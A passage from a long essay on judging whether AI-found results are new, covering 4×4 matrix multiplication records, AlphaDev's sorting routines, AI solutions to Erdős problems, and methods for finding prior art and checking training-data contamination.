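- p₁ = a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₂₂b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₂
- p₄ = a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₁₁
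- −p₅ = −a₁₁b₂₂ − a₁₂b₂₂
- p₇ = a₁₂b₂₁ + a₁₂b₂₂ − a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₂₂

Everything cancels except a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁, which is the correct entry.

In every product, the a's stay to the left of the b's, so the formulas also work when the entries are themselves matrices, for which the order of multiplication matters. To multiply two 4×4 matrices, you can cut each into four 2×2 blocks and apply the scheme to the blocks. That takes seven block products, each of which takes seven multiplications of numbers, for a total of 49 instead of the usual 64.

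The same trick can be applied recursively to blocks within blocks. A scheme that multiplies 4×4 matrices with m multiplications then multiplies n×n matrices, where n = 4^k, with m^k = n^(log₄ m) multiplications. The exponent is about 2.807 for m = 49, 2.792 for m = 48 and 2.777 for m = 47. Despite these small differences, for matrices of size 1,024 the 48-multiplication scheme uses about 10% fewer multiplications than the 49-multiplication scheme, and the 47-multiplication scheme uses about 19% fewer.

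### The record for 4×4 matrices

In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which adapted AlphaZero's method to this problem, found a scheme with 47 multiplications that works in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. For 5×5 matrices in the same arithmetic, AlphaTensor found a scheme with 96. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer transformed that scheme into one with 95.

AlphaEvolve followed in 2025 with an algorithm for 4×4 matrices that uses 48 multiplications over the complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls this the first such algorithm, and *ResearchEVO* (2026) describes it as the first improvement over Strassen's method in 56 years. The *ResearchEVO* claim is false as stated, because AlphaTensor had already improved on Strassen's method modulo 2, and others had improved on it many times for very large matrices.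 *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (Moran, Schwartz and Yuan, 2026) reports that the best proven exponent was below 2.371339 by early 2026, though many of the methods behind such results are faster only for astronomically large matrices. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports a further improvement to that exponent, which is a separate record from the 4×4 one.

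The narrower claim, about 4×4 matrices over the complex numbers, also has a problem. *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations* (Kaporin, 2024) reported a scheme with 48 multiplications, and the journal received the paper in March 2024, more than a year before AlphaEvolve's announcement. Kaporin found the scheme by numerically solving the equations that every correct scheme must satisfy. The paper's reference list describes it as exact "up to the floating point tolerance", meaning that the equations hold to within a computer's rounding error. That may not satisfy someone who insists on exact coefficients, but specialists cite the scheme as an earlier result, so claiming "first" without mentioning Kaporin is at best incomplete.

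The complex numbers turned out to be unnecessary. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) converts AlphaEvolve's scheme into one with rational coefficients. It works in any number system that allows division by 2, which excludes arithmetic modulo 2. As of 5 October 2026, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) still gives the record as 48 multiplications in systems that allow division by 2 and 47 in arithmetic modulo 2.

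### Older schemes with as few or fewer

Much older schemes reach 48 and even 46, but they need entries that commute, meaning that xy = yx. Shmuel Winograd published the basic trick in 1968. To get a₁b₁ + a₂b₂, compute

(a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂

This uses three multiplications instead of two, but a₁a₂ depends only on the row and b₁b₂ only on the column, so you can compute each once and reuse it for several entries. For 4×4 matrices, each of the 16 entries needs two mixed products, which makes 32. Each of the four rows and four columns also needs two products, which adds 16 for a total of 48. Abraham Waksman reduced this to 46 in 1970 with a method that also divides by 2.

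The trick fails on blocks because the expanded bracket contains b₂a₂ where the answer needs a₂b₂. These are equal for numbers but usually not for matrices. You can use Waksman's scheme to multiply two 4×4 matrices of numbers, but you can't apply it recursively to blocks, so it gives no bound on the exponent of matrix multiplication.

| Condition on the entries | Multiplications | Found by | Exponent |
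|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | Strassen's scheme used twice | 2.807 |
| Arithmetic modulo 2 | 47 | AlphaTensor, 2022 | 2.777 |
| Complex numbers | 48 | Kaporin, 2024; AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 2.792 |
| Division by 2 allowed | 48 | Dumas and colleagues, 2025 | 2.792 |
| Entries commute, division by 2 allowed | 46 | Waksman, 1970 | none |

The schemes in the first four rows also work on blocks of such numbers. Critics who cite Waksman against AlphaEvolve are right if the task is to multiply two grids of numbers with as few multiplications as possible, but not if the scheme has to work recursively, which is why most specialists care about the count. A claim that leaves out the word "non-commutative" is open to this objection.

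### When two schemes count as one

Two schemes with the same number of multiplications can look different and still be the same under a change of basis. For example, swapping the two columns of A and the two rows of B doesn't change the product AB, so Strassen's formulas still give the correct answer when applied to the swapped matrices. In terms of the original entries, his first product becomes (a₁₂ + a₂₁)(b₂₁ + b₁₂), and the other six change too. A reader comparing the two lists of formulas could easily mistake the second for a new scheme.

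The general version replaces A with XAY⁻¹ and B with YBZ⁻¹, where X, Y and Z are any fixed invertible matrices. The Y's cancel, leaving X(AB)Z⁻¹, and you undo X and Z at the end. Multiplying by fixed numbers doesn't add to the count, which includes only products of a combination of A's entries with a combination of B's. Specialists call two schemes equivalent if one can be turned into the other by such changes and a few others, such as rescaling and transposing. Hans de Groote proved in 1978 that all seven-multiplication schemes for 2×2 matrices are equivalent to Strassen's, so under this definition nobody can discover a new one.

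To show that two schemes are not equivalent, you need a property that a change of basis cannot alter. Moran and colleagues proved that no scheme with real coefficients is equivalent to Kaporin's. AlphaEvolve's scheme is equivalent to one with rational coefficients, so it is not equivalent to Kaporin's. So although Kaporin reached 48 multiplications first, AlphaEvolve did not rediscover his scheme.

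DeepMind also reported that AlphaTensor had found thousands of inequivalent schemes for 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications in ordinary arithmetic, meaning that no change of basis turns any of them into another, or into Strassen's scheme used twice. Inequivalent schemes need not be separate ideas, though, because they can differ by one small step. Kauers and Moosbauer's search method moves between schemes by steps called flips. If a scheme computes the products uv and uw, a flip replaces uv with u(v + w), and you recover uv by subtracting uw. Two inequivalent schemes can be one flip apart, so a rule that also treated schemes connected by flips as the same would give a much smaller count.

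Equivalent schemes can also differ in ways that matter to users. Strassen's formulas need 18 additions and subtractions, while Winograd's equivalent version needs 15. The first rational 48 scheme needed 315 operations besides the multiplications, and by October 2026 Dumas and colleagues had an equivalent one that needs 204. Used recursively, that version takes about 7.375n^2.792 operations in all, against about 6n^2.807 for Winograd's. Judging by these leading terms alone, the 48 scheme does less total arithmetic only for matrices with more than about a million rows, although versions that first convert the matrices to another basis should do less at smaller sizes. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2026) gives another equivalent version, which needs 284 operations besides the multiplications but has smaller rounding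 errors.

People have multiplied 3×3 matrices with 23 multiplications since 1976, and they now compete to reduce the number of additions. *So Many Ways to Multiply 3×3 Matrices* (2026) cites papers that lower the total from 60 additions to 51. Some of these totals count only the additions made after a change of basis, as in *A 52-Addition, Rank-23 Scheme for Exact 3 x 3 Matrix Multiplication* (2026), so they are not all directly comparable. Comparisons can also depend on which coefficients are allowed. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026) lists 68 schemes as "rediscovered" because they previously needed fractions and now need only whole numbers.

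### AlphaDev's sorting routines

AlphaDev, a DeepMind system from 2023, searched for short sequences of machine instructions that sort a few numbers. Its routine for three numbers has 17 instructions, one fewer than the human version DeepMind compared it with. It saves an instruction because once the program has arranged that B ≤ C, the smallest of A, B and C is the smaller of A and B, so the program doesn't need to check C again.

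DeepMind also claimed that its routines ran faster, with "lower latency than the state-of-the-art human benchmarks". *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) disputes this with a straightforward routine for sorting three numbers. It compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, but in the published timing AlphaDev's routine took about 6% longer. The author doesn't claim to have invented the faster routine, because someone had very likely written it before.

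The objection seriously weakens the claim about speed, at least for sorting three numbers on the hardware and compilers in that test. But "very likely to have been written before" is only a guess about the record, and a trick that is easy to find once you know about it may still not have been found before. The speed also depends on the data. *Improving Merge Sort and Quick Sort Performance by Utilizing Alphadev's Sorting Networks* (2025) put the routines inside quicksort and measured a speedup of about 1.25 times on random lists of 10,000 numbers, with smaller gains on longer lists.

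### What to state before claiming novelty

Most of these disputes would be shorter if the people announcing a result stated four things first:

1. The task, such as multiplying two 4×4 matrices or sorting three numbers.
2. The conditions, including the number system, whether the entries commute, and whether the result has to be exact.
3. The cost measure, such as multiplications, total operations, instructions or running time on a named machine.
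4. The transformations that leave a procedure the same, such as a change of basis or a renaming of variables.

The rule also works for games, though people seldom apply it there. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the position, so those are obvious transformations to allow. The number of surrounding stones that must match is a choice. If the whole board has to match, almost every move after the opening is new. If any shoulder hit on the fifth line counts, a single example in an old game record would make move 37 a rediscovery.

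## Searching for earlier human knowledge of the procedure

Once someone has defined what would count as the same procedure, others can look for it in earlier work. The Erdős problems have a good public record of such searches. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left thousands of questions in his papers and letters, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports 565 solved problems and 652 open ones as of August 2026.

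An "open" problem may be one that nobody has tried hard to solve. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) quotes a working definition under which a problem is open if, roughly, at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one.

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems marked open. Feng and colleagues explain that other people had already solved all ten and that GPT-5 had located their work, although the announcement sounded like a claim of ten new proofs. The literature search was still useful to Bloom, whose list was out of date.

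### Tao's wiki and the failures it leaves out

Interest in the site rose sharply after that, and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started a public wiki to track AI's contributions. Tao puts an AI solution in Section 1 of the wiki if nobody knows of an earlier one. This placement is provisional, and he moves the solution to Section 2 if someone finds an earlier one.

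The wiki is also a poor guide to how often AI succeeds. The Decoder reports Tao's warning that negative results rarely get published while positive ones go viral. It also describes a database of attempts on Erdős problems, built by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, which shows success rates of one to two percent, mostly on easier problems. Those rates may be too high, because "solved" means only that a model claimed a solution, according to the disclaimer on *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, which appears to be the database's own site.

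Feng and colleagues published their failures too. In December 2025 they ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini model, on all 700 problems then marked open. It returned 212 answers that its own checker thought might be correct, and mathematicians were able to grade 200 of them:

- 137 were wrong.
- 50 were correct but answered a question that Erdős had not meant to ask, often a trivial one.
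- 13 were correct and answered the intended question.

For five of the 13, Aletheia found a solution in the literature. For three more, it produced its own solution, and people later found an earlier one. The other five solutions, 0.7% of the 700, seemed new, but some solved only part of a problem. Feng and colleagues thought none of the five would make a research paper by itself.

The number of new solutions had once been nine. It fell as the team and outside experts learned more about the literature, and the team says this checking took longer than any other step. The number may have fallen again since, because Quanta Magazine describes the same project as solving four problems and finding old solutions to nine.

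If the low success rate means that the solved problems are mostly easy ones, a given solution is also less likely to be new. Somebody could have solved the problem in passing years ago, without knowing that Erdős had posed it.

### Problems 333, 281 and 728

A claimed solution to Erdős Problem 333 received a verdict within a few hours. The problem asks whether, for every sparse set A of whole numbers, there is a very thin set B such that every member of A is a sum of two members of B. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, posted a proof that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. He wrote that, to their knowledge, no language model had solved an open Erdős problem fully autonomously before.

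A user called KoishiChan then pointed to a 1977 paper by Erdős himself and Donald Newman, which contains a theorem that answers the question. Erdős had published the question in 1980, after the theorem. The theorem concerns finite sets, and extending it to the infinite sets in the question takes a further standard argument, so someone searching for the question's wording could easily miss it. Barreto admitted the mistake and asked other users to search the literature more carefully.

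The solution to Problem 281 was considered new for longer. The problem starts with an infinite list of whole numbers. For each number on the list, you pick a remainder and delete every integer that leaves that remainder when divided by the number. Suppose that this leaves almost no integers (a set of density zero), whichever remainders you pick. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether some fixed number of deletions, starting from the top of the list, must then leave less than, say, 1% of the integers for every choice of remainders.

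Neel Somani got a proof from GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026. Tao called it "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem, and put it in Section 1. Then KoishiChan noticed that two old theorems settle the question:

1. Rogers's theorem says that the deletions remove the least when every remainder is 0. With the numbers 2 and 4, for example, deleting the multiples of both removes only half of the integers, because the multiples of 4 are also multiples of 2. Deleting the even numbers and those that leave remainder 1 on division by 4 removes three quarters.
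2. That leaves only the case of multiples to check, and Harold Davenport and Erdős had proved what it needs in 1936.

Rogers's theorem is so obscure that Erdős apparently didn't know it when he posed the problem, and it seems not to be available online. Tao moved the problem to Section 2, though he noted that the new proof was still rather different from the older approach. The proof may well be new, even though the answer could have been derived decades ago. Feng and colleagues are inconsistent about this problem, calling the AI's work redundant in one place and listing it among the autonomous solutions in another.

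The AI solution to Problem 728, which concerns when certain numbers divide others, is still regarded as the first, though its novelty is modest. GPT-5.2 Pro produced the proof on 4 January 2026, after people had tightened the problem's original wording to rule out trivial answers. Nobody found an earlier solution, but the mathematician Carl Pomerance then wrote a short note showing that the methods of one of his earlier papers also solve the problem. Tao concluded that the AI solution was the first to address the problem explicitly.

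### Problem 1196

Problem 1196 has the best evidence for a new method, because people who knew the subject well had tried the problem and started differently.

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another. For example, {2, 5, 9, 21} is primitive, and so is the set of all primes. Erdős scored a primitive set by adding up 1/(a log a) over its members a. The score of the primes is about 1.637, and Jared Duker Lichtman proved in his doctoral work that no primitive set has a higher one. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if all the members are very large, the score can't be much more than 1. Lichtman could prove only an upper bound of about 1.399 for such sets.

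Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* reports that Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026 without knowing anything about its history. The model produced a proof from a single prompt.

Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, explain the method as a random path that goes down from a number through its divisors. At each step the path divides the current number n by some power of a prime p, and it takes each such step with probability log p / log n. From 12 there are three possible steps:

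| Divide by | Arrive at | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | log 2 / log 12 ≈ 0.28 |
| 4 | 3 | log 2 / log 12 ≈ 0.28 |
| 3 | 4 | log 3 / log 12 ≈ 0.44 |

The probabilities add up to 1 because 2 × 2 × 3 = 12, so the three logarithms add up to log 12.

Every number on the path divides all the numbers before it, so a path can contain at most one member of a primitive set. The probabilities of its passing through each member therefore add up to at most 1. With a suitable random starting point, the probability of passing through a large number n is at least 1/(n log n), apart from a correction that vanishes as n grows. Erdős's score is the sum of 1/(n log n) over the set, so it can be only slightly more than 1 when all the members are large.

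In retrospect, earlier papers had also used a path, but theirs always divides by the largest prime factor, so from 12 it can only go 12, 4, 2, 1. Alexeev and colleagues note that an argument using only this path's properties would miss the conjectured bound by a factor of about 1.78.

The formula behind the new approach was well known in related parts of mathematics. Its use on this problem seems to be new, and Alexeev and colleagues think people had overlooked it since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935. Tao told Scientific American that everyone who had worked on the problem began with the same standard moves, and "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one".

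This is much better evidence than an outsider's search that finds nothing, since Lichtman and Tao co-wrote the paper and Lichtman held the previous record. The method also settled a second conjecture from 1966 and gave a shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem about the primes. But the readable version of the proof is partly human work. Lichtman called the raw proof "actually quite poor", and experts had to work out what it meant.

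### The unit-distance result

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures. The conjecture concerns the maximum number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane.

Erdős used a square grid. A point well inside a large grid has 8 others at distance √5, because 5 = 1² + 2², and 16 at distance √65, because 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². He chose numbers that are sums of two squares in more and more ways, and shrank the grid so that the corresponding distance became 1. The number of pairs at distance 1 then grows very slightly faster than n. He conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement of points does essentially better, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs is below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

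The model found sets of n points with at least n^(1+ε) unit distances, for some fixed positive ε. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler version in which ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Any fixed positive ε refutes the conjecture, even one this small.

The *Remarks*, written by nine mathematicians, separates what was new from what was already in the literature. People had already thought of treating each grid point as a number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1, and then replacing these numbers with those of a richer system, called a number field. They also knew how to build infinite sequences of number fields with the right properties, and had used them in coding theory and sphere packing. The step that produces many numbers of size exactly 1 resembles an argument by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh.

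The model combined these in a new way. It kept the size limit on the points fixed and used number fields of higher and higher degree (the degree is the number of whole-number coordinates needed to write one element, which is 2 for the grid). The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is instead to fix one number field and take more and more of its points. Will Sawin shows that this gives the same bound as the grid whichever field you choose, so trying it would not suggest that the field matters.

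Jacob Tsimerman had once looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

Melanie Matchett Wood points out that the model's paper did not properly cite the closely related work. When a human author omits such work, mathematicians assume the author didn't know it. They can't assume that about a model that was probably trained on it, so the references in an AI's paper are a poor guide to earlier work.

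### How to search

These cases suggest how to look for prior art, meaning any earlier human record of the procedure, published or not.

The first step is to restate the result in other vocabularies. In Problem 1089, Erdős asked how many points in d dimensions are needed to guarantee at least n different distances between them. Eiichi and Etsuko Bannai had worked on "s-distance sets", sets of points with at most s different distances. The number Erdős wanted is one more than the size of the largest such set with s = n − 1. They had answered his question in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that he had asked it, and someone searching for Erdős's phrasing could easily miss the remark.

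Then search neighbouring fields, including places where researchers seldom look. Problem 397 asks whether only finitely many products of central binomial coefficients are equal. The central binomial coefficient C(m) is the number of ways to choose m things from 2m. Aletheia found an endless family of equal products, beginning with

C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49)

You can check this by hand, since C(50) is 3.96 times C(49), and both 20 × 70 × 3.96 and 6 × 924 equal 5,544. Essentially the same question had appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team, and someone on a forum had called it "too easy". For problem 659, a 2014 blog post by Adam Sheffer already contained nearly all of the solution.

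Specialists are worth asking because they remember things that a search engine can't find, and they may know of unpublished work. For example, Carl Darby solved problem 591 but never published his solution, which is on record because other papers mention it.

Finally, it helps to publish the claim where other people can challenge it. A stranger answered the post about problem 333 within hours. But this depends on people having time to read the claims, and Bloom told Quanta Magazine that users increasingly post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read.

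Running a proof through Lean does not help with any of this, because Lean has no information about who proved the result before.

### Two tests from patent law

Patent examiners face a similar problem and apply two tests. An invention fails the novelty test if a single earlier source describes all of it. It fails the non-obviousness test if a person with ordinary skill in the field, whom the law presumes to know all the earlier sources, could have reached it by combining or adjusting them.

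Applied loosely to the five problems, the tests give these results:

| Problem | Did one earlier source contain the answer? | Would it have been obvious to a specialist? |
|---|---|---|
| 333 | Yes, apart from a standard extra step | Yes |
| 281 | No, but two theorems together imply it | Yes, to anyone who knew Rogers's theorem |
| 728 | Not as far as anyone knows | Probably, from Pomerance's methods |
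| 1196 | Not as far as anyone knows | No, since specialists tried and got stuck |
| Unit distance | Not as far as anyone knows | Probably not, but experts differ |

Having two tests helps most with problem 281, where people using only the first test would have to call the answer new because nobody had written the two theorems down together. The table covers only the answer, and the AI's different proof would need its own row.

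It is hard to judge whether a solution was obvious once you have seen it. Wood believes that the experts behind the *Remarks* would have found the counterexample if someone had brought them together to look for one. Tsimerman warns that people are tempted to call a proof obvious once they have read it. American courts have the same difficulty with hindsight, so they also consider the history, such as whether others had tried and failed.

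The 80 years of failure on the unit distance problem are less impressive than they sound. Bloom points out that most people were probably trying to prove the conjecture, because Erdős believed it. To find the counterexample, a good mathematician had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove the conjecture, believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough class field theory (a specialised part of number theory) to complete the argument. Few people would have met all four conditions. Alon and colleagues therefore give good evidence that the result was hard to reach, but weaker evidence that any one step was hard.

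Patent law is a poor test of novelty here in other ways. It generally counts earlier knowledge only if the public could have consulted it, so the ferry loadmaster's private logbook would not defeat a patent, even though it disproves a claim that nobody had the idea before. Obviousness also matters less here, because an obvious result is still new knowledge if nobody had worked it out, whereas a government has good reason to refuse a monopoly on an obvious invention.

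The skilled person is the worst fit. This hypothetical person has read everything in the field but has only ordinary imagination, which is closer to a common description of a language model than to any mathematician. If skilled people may use such models, almost anything a model finds from one prompt becomes obvious, including the solution to problem 1196. Anyone applying the test should therefore specify the people, date, and tools they have in mind.

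### What an empty search proves

A search that finds nothing makes it more likely that a result is new. How much more likely depends on two numbers. Let p be the chance, before the search, that the result is new, and let s be the chance that the search would find prior art if there were any. If the result is new, the search always comes back empty. If it is old, the search comes back empty with probability 1 − s. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the result is new after an empty search is

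p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − s))

Suppose p = 0.3 and s = 0.8. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured either one properly. Out of 100 such claims, 30 are new and 70 are old. The search identifies 56 of the old ones and misses 14, so 44 claims remain, of which 30 (68%) are new. A second search that is equally good and independent of the first identifies 80% of the 14 missed claims, leaving about 3. About 91% of the remaining claims are then new.

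The starting value makes a large difference, as the same calculation shows for other values of p:

| Chance before searching | After one empty search | After two independent ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

For an easy problem that few people have cared about, p should be low. In the Aletheia project, five of the 13 meaningful solutions (38%) seemed new at publication, but Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty. They find it "highly plausible" that people discovered even these five long ago but didn't think them important enough to publish.

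Unpublished knowledge also limits what searching can show. If 10 of the 70 old results exist only in private notes that no search can reach, no amount of searching will identify them as old. The chance that a remaining claim is new therefore cannot exceed 30 in 40, or 75%.

The 91% figure also assumes that the two searches are independent, but searches by two similar language models are not. The models have learned from much the same text, they search the same web pages, and they tend to rephrase a question in the same ways. If a theorem isn't online, as seems to be the case for Rogers's, both are likely to miss it. If the second model finds only 20% of what the first one missed, about 11 of the 14 old claims survive, and the chance that a surviving claim is new rises from 68% to just 73%. A specialist who has worked on the problem for years, or a stranger with access to a good library, is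 more likely than a second similar model to find what the first search missed.

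## Finding out where the system got the procedure

Even a perfect search of the literature would not show how a system got a procedure. The system may have worked out for itself something that people published decades ago. It may also have repeated someone's unpublished idea, which would seem new because the search would not find it.

How hard it is to find out where a system got a procedure depends mostly on what the system trained on. AlphaZero had only the rules and its own games, so it can't have copied a move from a human game, and anyone with the training code can confirm this. A language model trains on a huge amount of human text and stores what it learns in billions of numbers called weights. Nobody can read a list of theorems or tricks from the weights, so they may contain all or part of an answer without anyone knowing. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve fall between the two. Their logs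 can show how the scores rose from one program to the next, but a language model wrote the programs and could have used a trick from a paper in its training data.

A language model can get an idea from its training text, from documents it reads while it works, or from the people who write its prompts.

### Searching the training text

The most direct test is to search the training text for the answer, but this is possible for only a few models. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training text of its OLMo models, and in 2025 it released OLMoTrace, a tool that finds passages of a model's output that occur word for word in that text. The companies with the strongest models keep their training text private.

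Even with the text, a search for matching words can easily miss a matching idea. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025), Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi gave 13 experts 50 research documents written by language models and asked them to look for similar existing work. Earlier studies had instead asked experts how novel AI-written research ideas seemed. In 24% of the documents, the experts found either a method that matched an earlier one step by step or substantial borrowing from earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi then checked these cases with the people who wrote the earlier papers. The documents didn't credit the originals, and automatic plagiarism detectors were poor at catching the borrowing.

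With only 50 documents, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 37%, or higher if the experts missed some sources. But resemblance does not prove copying, because a model could combine the same common ingredients without having stored the earlier paper's idea. Whether the model copied the idea matters a lot for deciding if the model originated it, but not for deciding if the idea is new.

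### Why a controlled test doesn't remove contamination

Contamination means that a system's training data contained the answer or most of it. Adamczewski and Bloom list it among five faults in the evidence from announced AI solutions in *FrontierMath Erdős*, a 2026 paper from the research institute Epoch AI. Tao had identified the first four: failures go unreported, costs are often undisclosed, nobody knows how much people helped, and nobody knows how much of the answer was already in the literature. The fifth is that nobody compares different models on the same problems.

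Their own test uses 68 conjectures from Bloom's list. Each model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with $300 of computing, 72 hours, and no human help or internet connection. The results cover every attempt.

This fixes every fault except contamination, because the others all come from how people run and report the attempts. Contamination happens earlier, during training, and cutting off the internet during the test doesn't remove what the model has already absorbed into its weights.

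Adamczewski and Bloom therefore deal with contamination by using problems with no known solution. Nobody knew of a proof or disproof of any of the 68 conjectures in August 2026, so a model whose training ended before then can't have memorised a published one. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, resolved two of the conjectures within the budget, and four other models resolved none. In further attempts, many with a larger budget, GPT-6 Astra resolved another three.

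An open problem has no complete published answer, but parts of an answer may already be in print. The test gives the models access to many possible parts, since they can read an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small, overlooked change to a known method, and that experts need time to tell such a change from a significant new idea. Bloom considers the solution to problem 571 the most difficult of the five, and it is still unclear how it relates to the large existing literature on the problem.

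### Problems whose answers nobody had published

First Proof, an exercise that began in February 2026, uses problems that people have already solved. *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) reports that eleven mathematicians took ten pieces of their own finished but unpublished proofs and gave AI systems a week to prove them. A success is therefore a rediscovery, which can't show that a model found anything new to humanity but is good evidence that it did not simply recall a published proof.

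The hard part is making sure an answer is unpublished. The organisers first tried their questions on language models to check that the answers weren't in the training data. Even so, a solution to one problem, from the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, turned up online within days. He had forgotten about a partial proof on his personal website, and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had kept a copy.

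In the first round, contestants ran the models themselves, so human help is hard to rule out. For the second round, according to Adamczewski and Bloom, the organisers ran four AI systems, and thirty expert referees reviewed the 39 submissions double-blind. On seven of the ten problems, at least one submission received a passing grade. The referees also assessed novelty and citation accuracy, which a Lean check can't assess.

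### Training a model only on old text

Another way to rule out a published answer is to train a model only on text from before a discovery and see whether the model makes the discovery. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes a case that would suit this test well. In 1986 Don Swanson connected research on fish oil with research on Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which blood vessels in the fingers and toes narrow too much in the cold. One set of papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and another that patients with Raynaud's tend to have viscous blood. Anyone who read both could have inferred that fish oil might help these patients, but no publication had linked the two findings.

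Someone could train a model on text up to the end of 1985 and ask what might help people with Raynaud's. If it suggested fish oil for the right reason, it could not have copied Swanson. Both halves of the idea would have been in its training text, but Swanson also had both halves available to him, and his contribution was putting them together. Asking the model whether fish oil helps would give away most of the answer.

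The test is hard to run properly. Later text can get into the training data through wrong dates or through old papers reprinted with new introductions. There is also less old text to train on, so the model will probably be weaker than current ones. If it fails, nobody can tell whether the discovery could not be made from the older text or the model was too weak to make it.

### Repeating the run and keeping the logs

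Running a model several times on the same problem gives some evidence of whether it is recalling a stored proof, since a recalled proof should be much the same each time. GPT-6 Astra solved problem 126 in all four of its attempts, and after a first look Adamczewski and Bloom count three distinct arguments among the four proofs.

The problem is to take n different whole numbers, add every pair, and count the primes that divide at least one of the sums. For 1, 3 and 5, the sums are 4, 6 and 8, so the primes are 2 and 3. Erdős wanted a proof that the number of primes must grow faster than log n. The three arguments give lower bounds of n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2), up to a constant factor. Recalling a single source would not easily produce three different bounds. But when all the runs agree, as both disproofs of problem 1 seem to, the agreement is little evidence about whether the system recalled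 the argument, since there may be only one natural argument to find.

Repeats are more informative if the experimenter removes a hint between them. If a model succeeds with a hint in its prompt and never without it, its success depended largely on the hint. Testing this takes more runs than people might expect. GPT-6 Astra solved problem 548 in one of three attempts. If its true success rate is one in three, and the experimenter removes a hint that made no difference, three new attempts would still all fail about 30% of the time, because (2/3)³ ≈ 0.30. This would wrongly suggest that the hint mattered. With ten new attempts, the chance that all of them fail drops to about 2%.

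A full log of prompts, documents, runs and human edits shows what people contributed, but it can't rule out that some of the procedure came from the training data, because a model can write out plausible steps towards an answer it has already learned.

### Google's co-scientist and the borrowed tails

Hassabis's example of a hypothesis that an AI "independently arrived" at is a good case for these tests. The AI was Google's co-scientist, which Google announced in February 2025. It is a group of language-model agents that, in King's summary, generate, debate, rank and refine hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, gave it a question whose answer his group had found in the laboratory but not yet published.

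The question was about cf-PICIs, stretches of DNA that sit in bacterial chromosomes and spread inside virus particles. It was puzzling that the same cf-PICIs appear in many species of bacteria, because a phage (a virus that infects bacteria) can usually infect only a narrow range of hosts. A phage particle has a head that holds the DNA and, in the phages that matter here, a tail that attaches to the bacterium and largely determines which bacteria the particle can enter. Cf-PICIs make their own heads but have no tails. The group's answer was that they take tails from several different phages, which lets them enter several species.

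Within two days, the co-scientist returned a ranked list of hypotheses with this one at the top. Penadés told the BBC he had emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

In March 2025, New Scientist reported that the system had been given a 2023 paper by Penadés's own group. The paper's main finding, stated in its title, was that these pieces of DNA steal only the tails of phages to spread. The system therefore already had the idea of tail theft, and had to add that tails from different phages would let the DNA into different species. Penadés told the magazine that everything had already been published, but in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together.

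Google's supporters can fairly say that the complete hypothesis wasn't in print, so the system can't have copied it from a publication. Penadés, who knew the material very well, was impressed. But it is misleading to say that the system reached the hypothesis "independently", because it had the group's own paper and a question that already identified the puzzle. The remaining step resembles Swanson's but was shorter, because a single paper contained most of the idea.

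Later in 2025, the journal *Cell* published the group's experiments and a paper on the AI's hypothesis. The experiments support the hypothesis, but they don't show where the AI got it. Rerunning the system without the 2023 paper wouldn't settle that either, because the underlying model may have been trained on it. The rerun would need a model whose training text ended before the paper came out.

### The enzymes that two groups found

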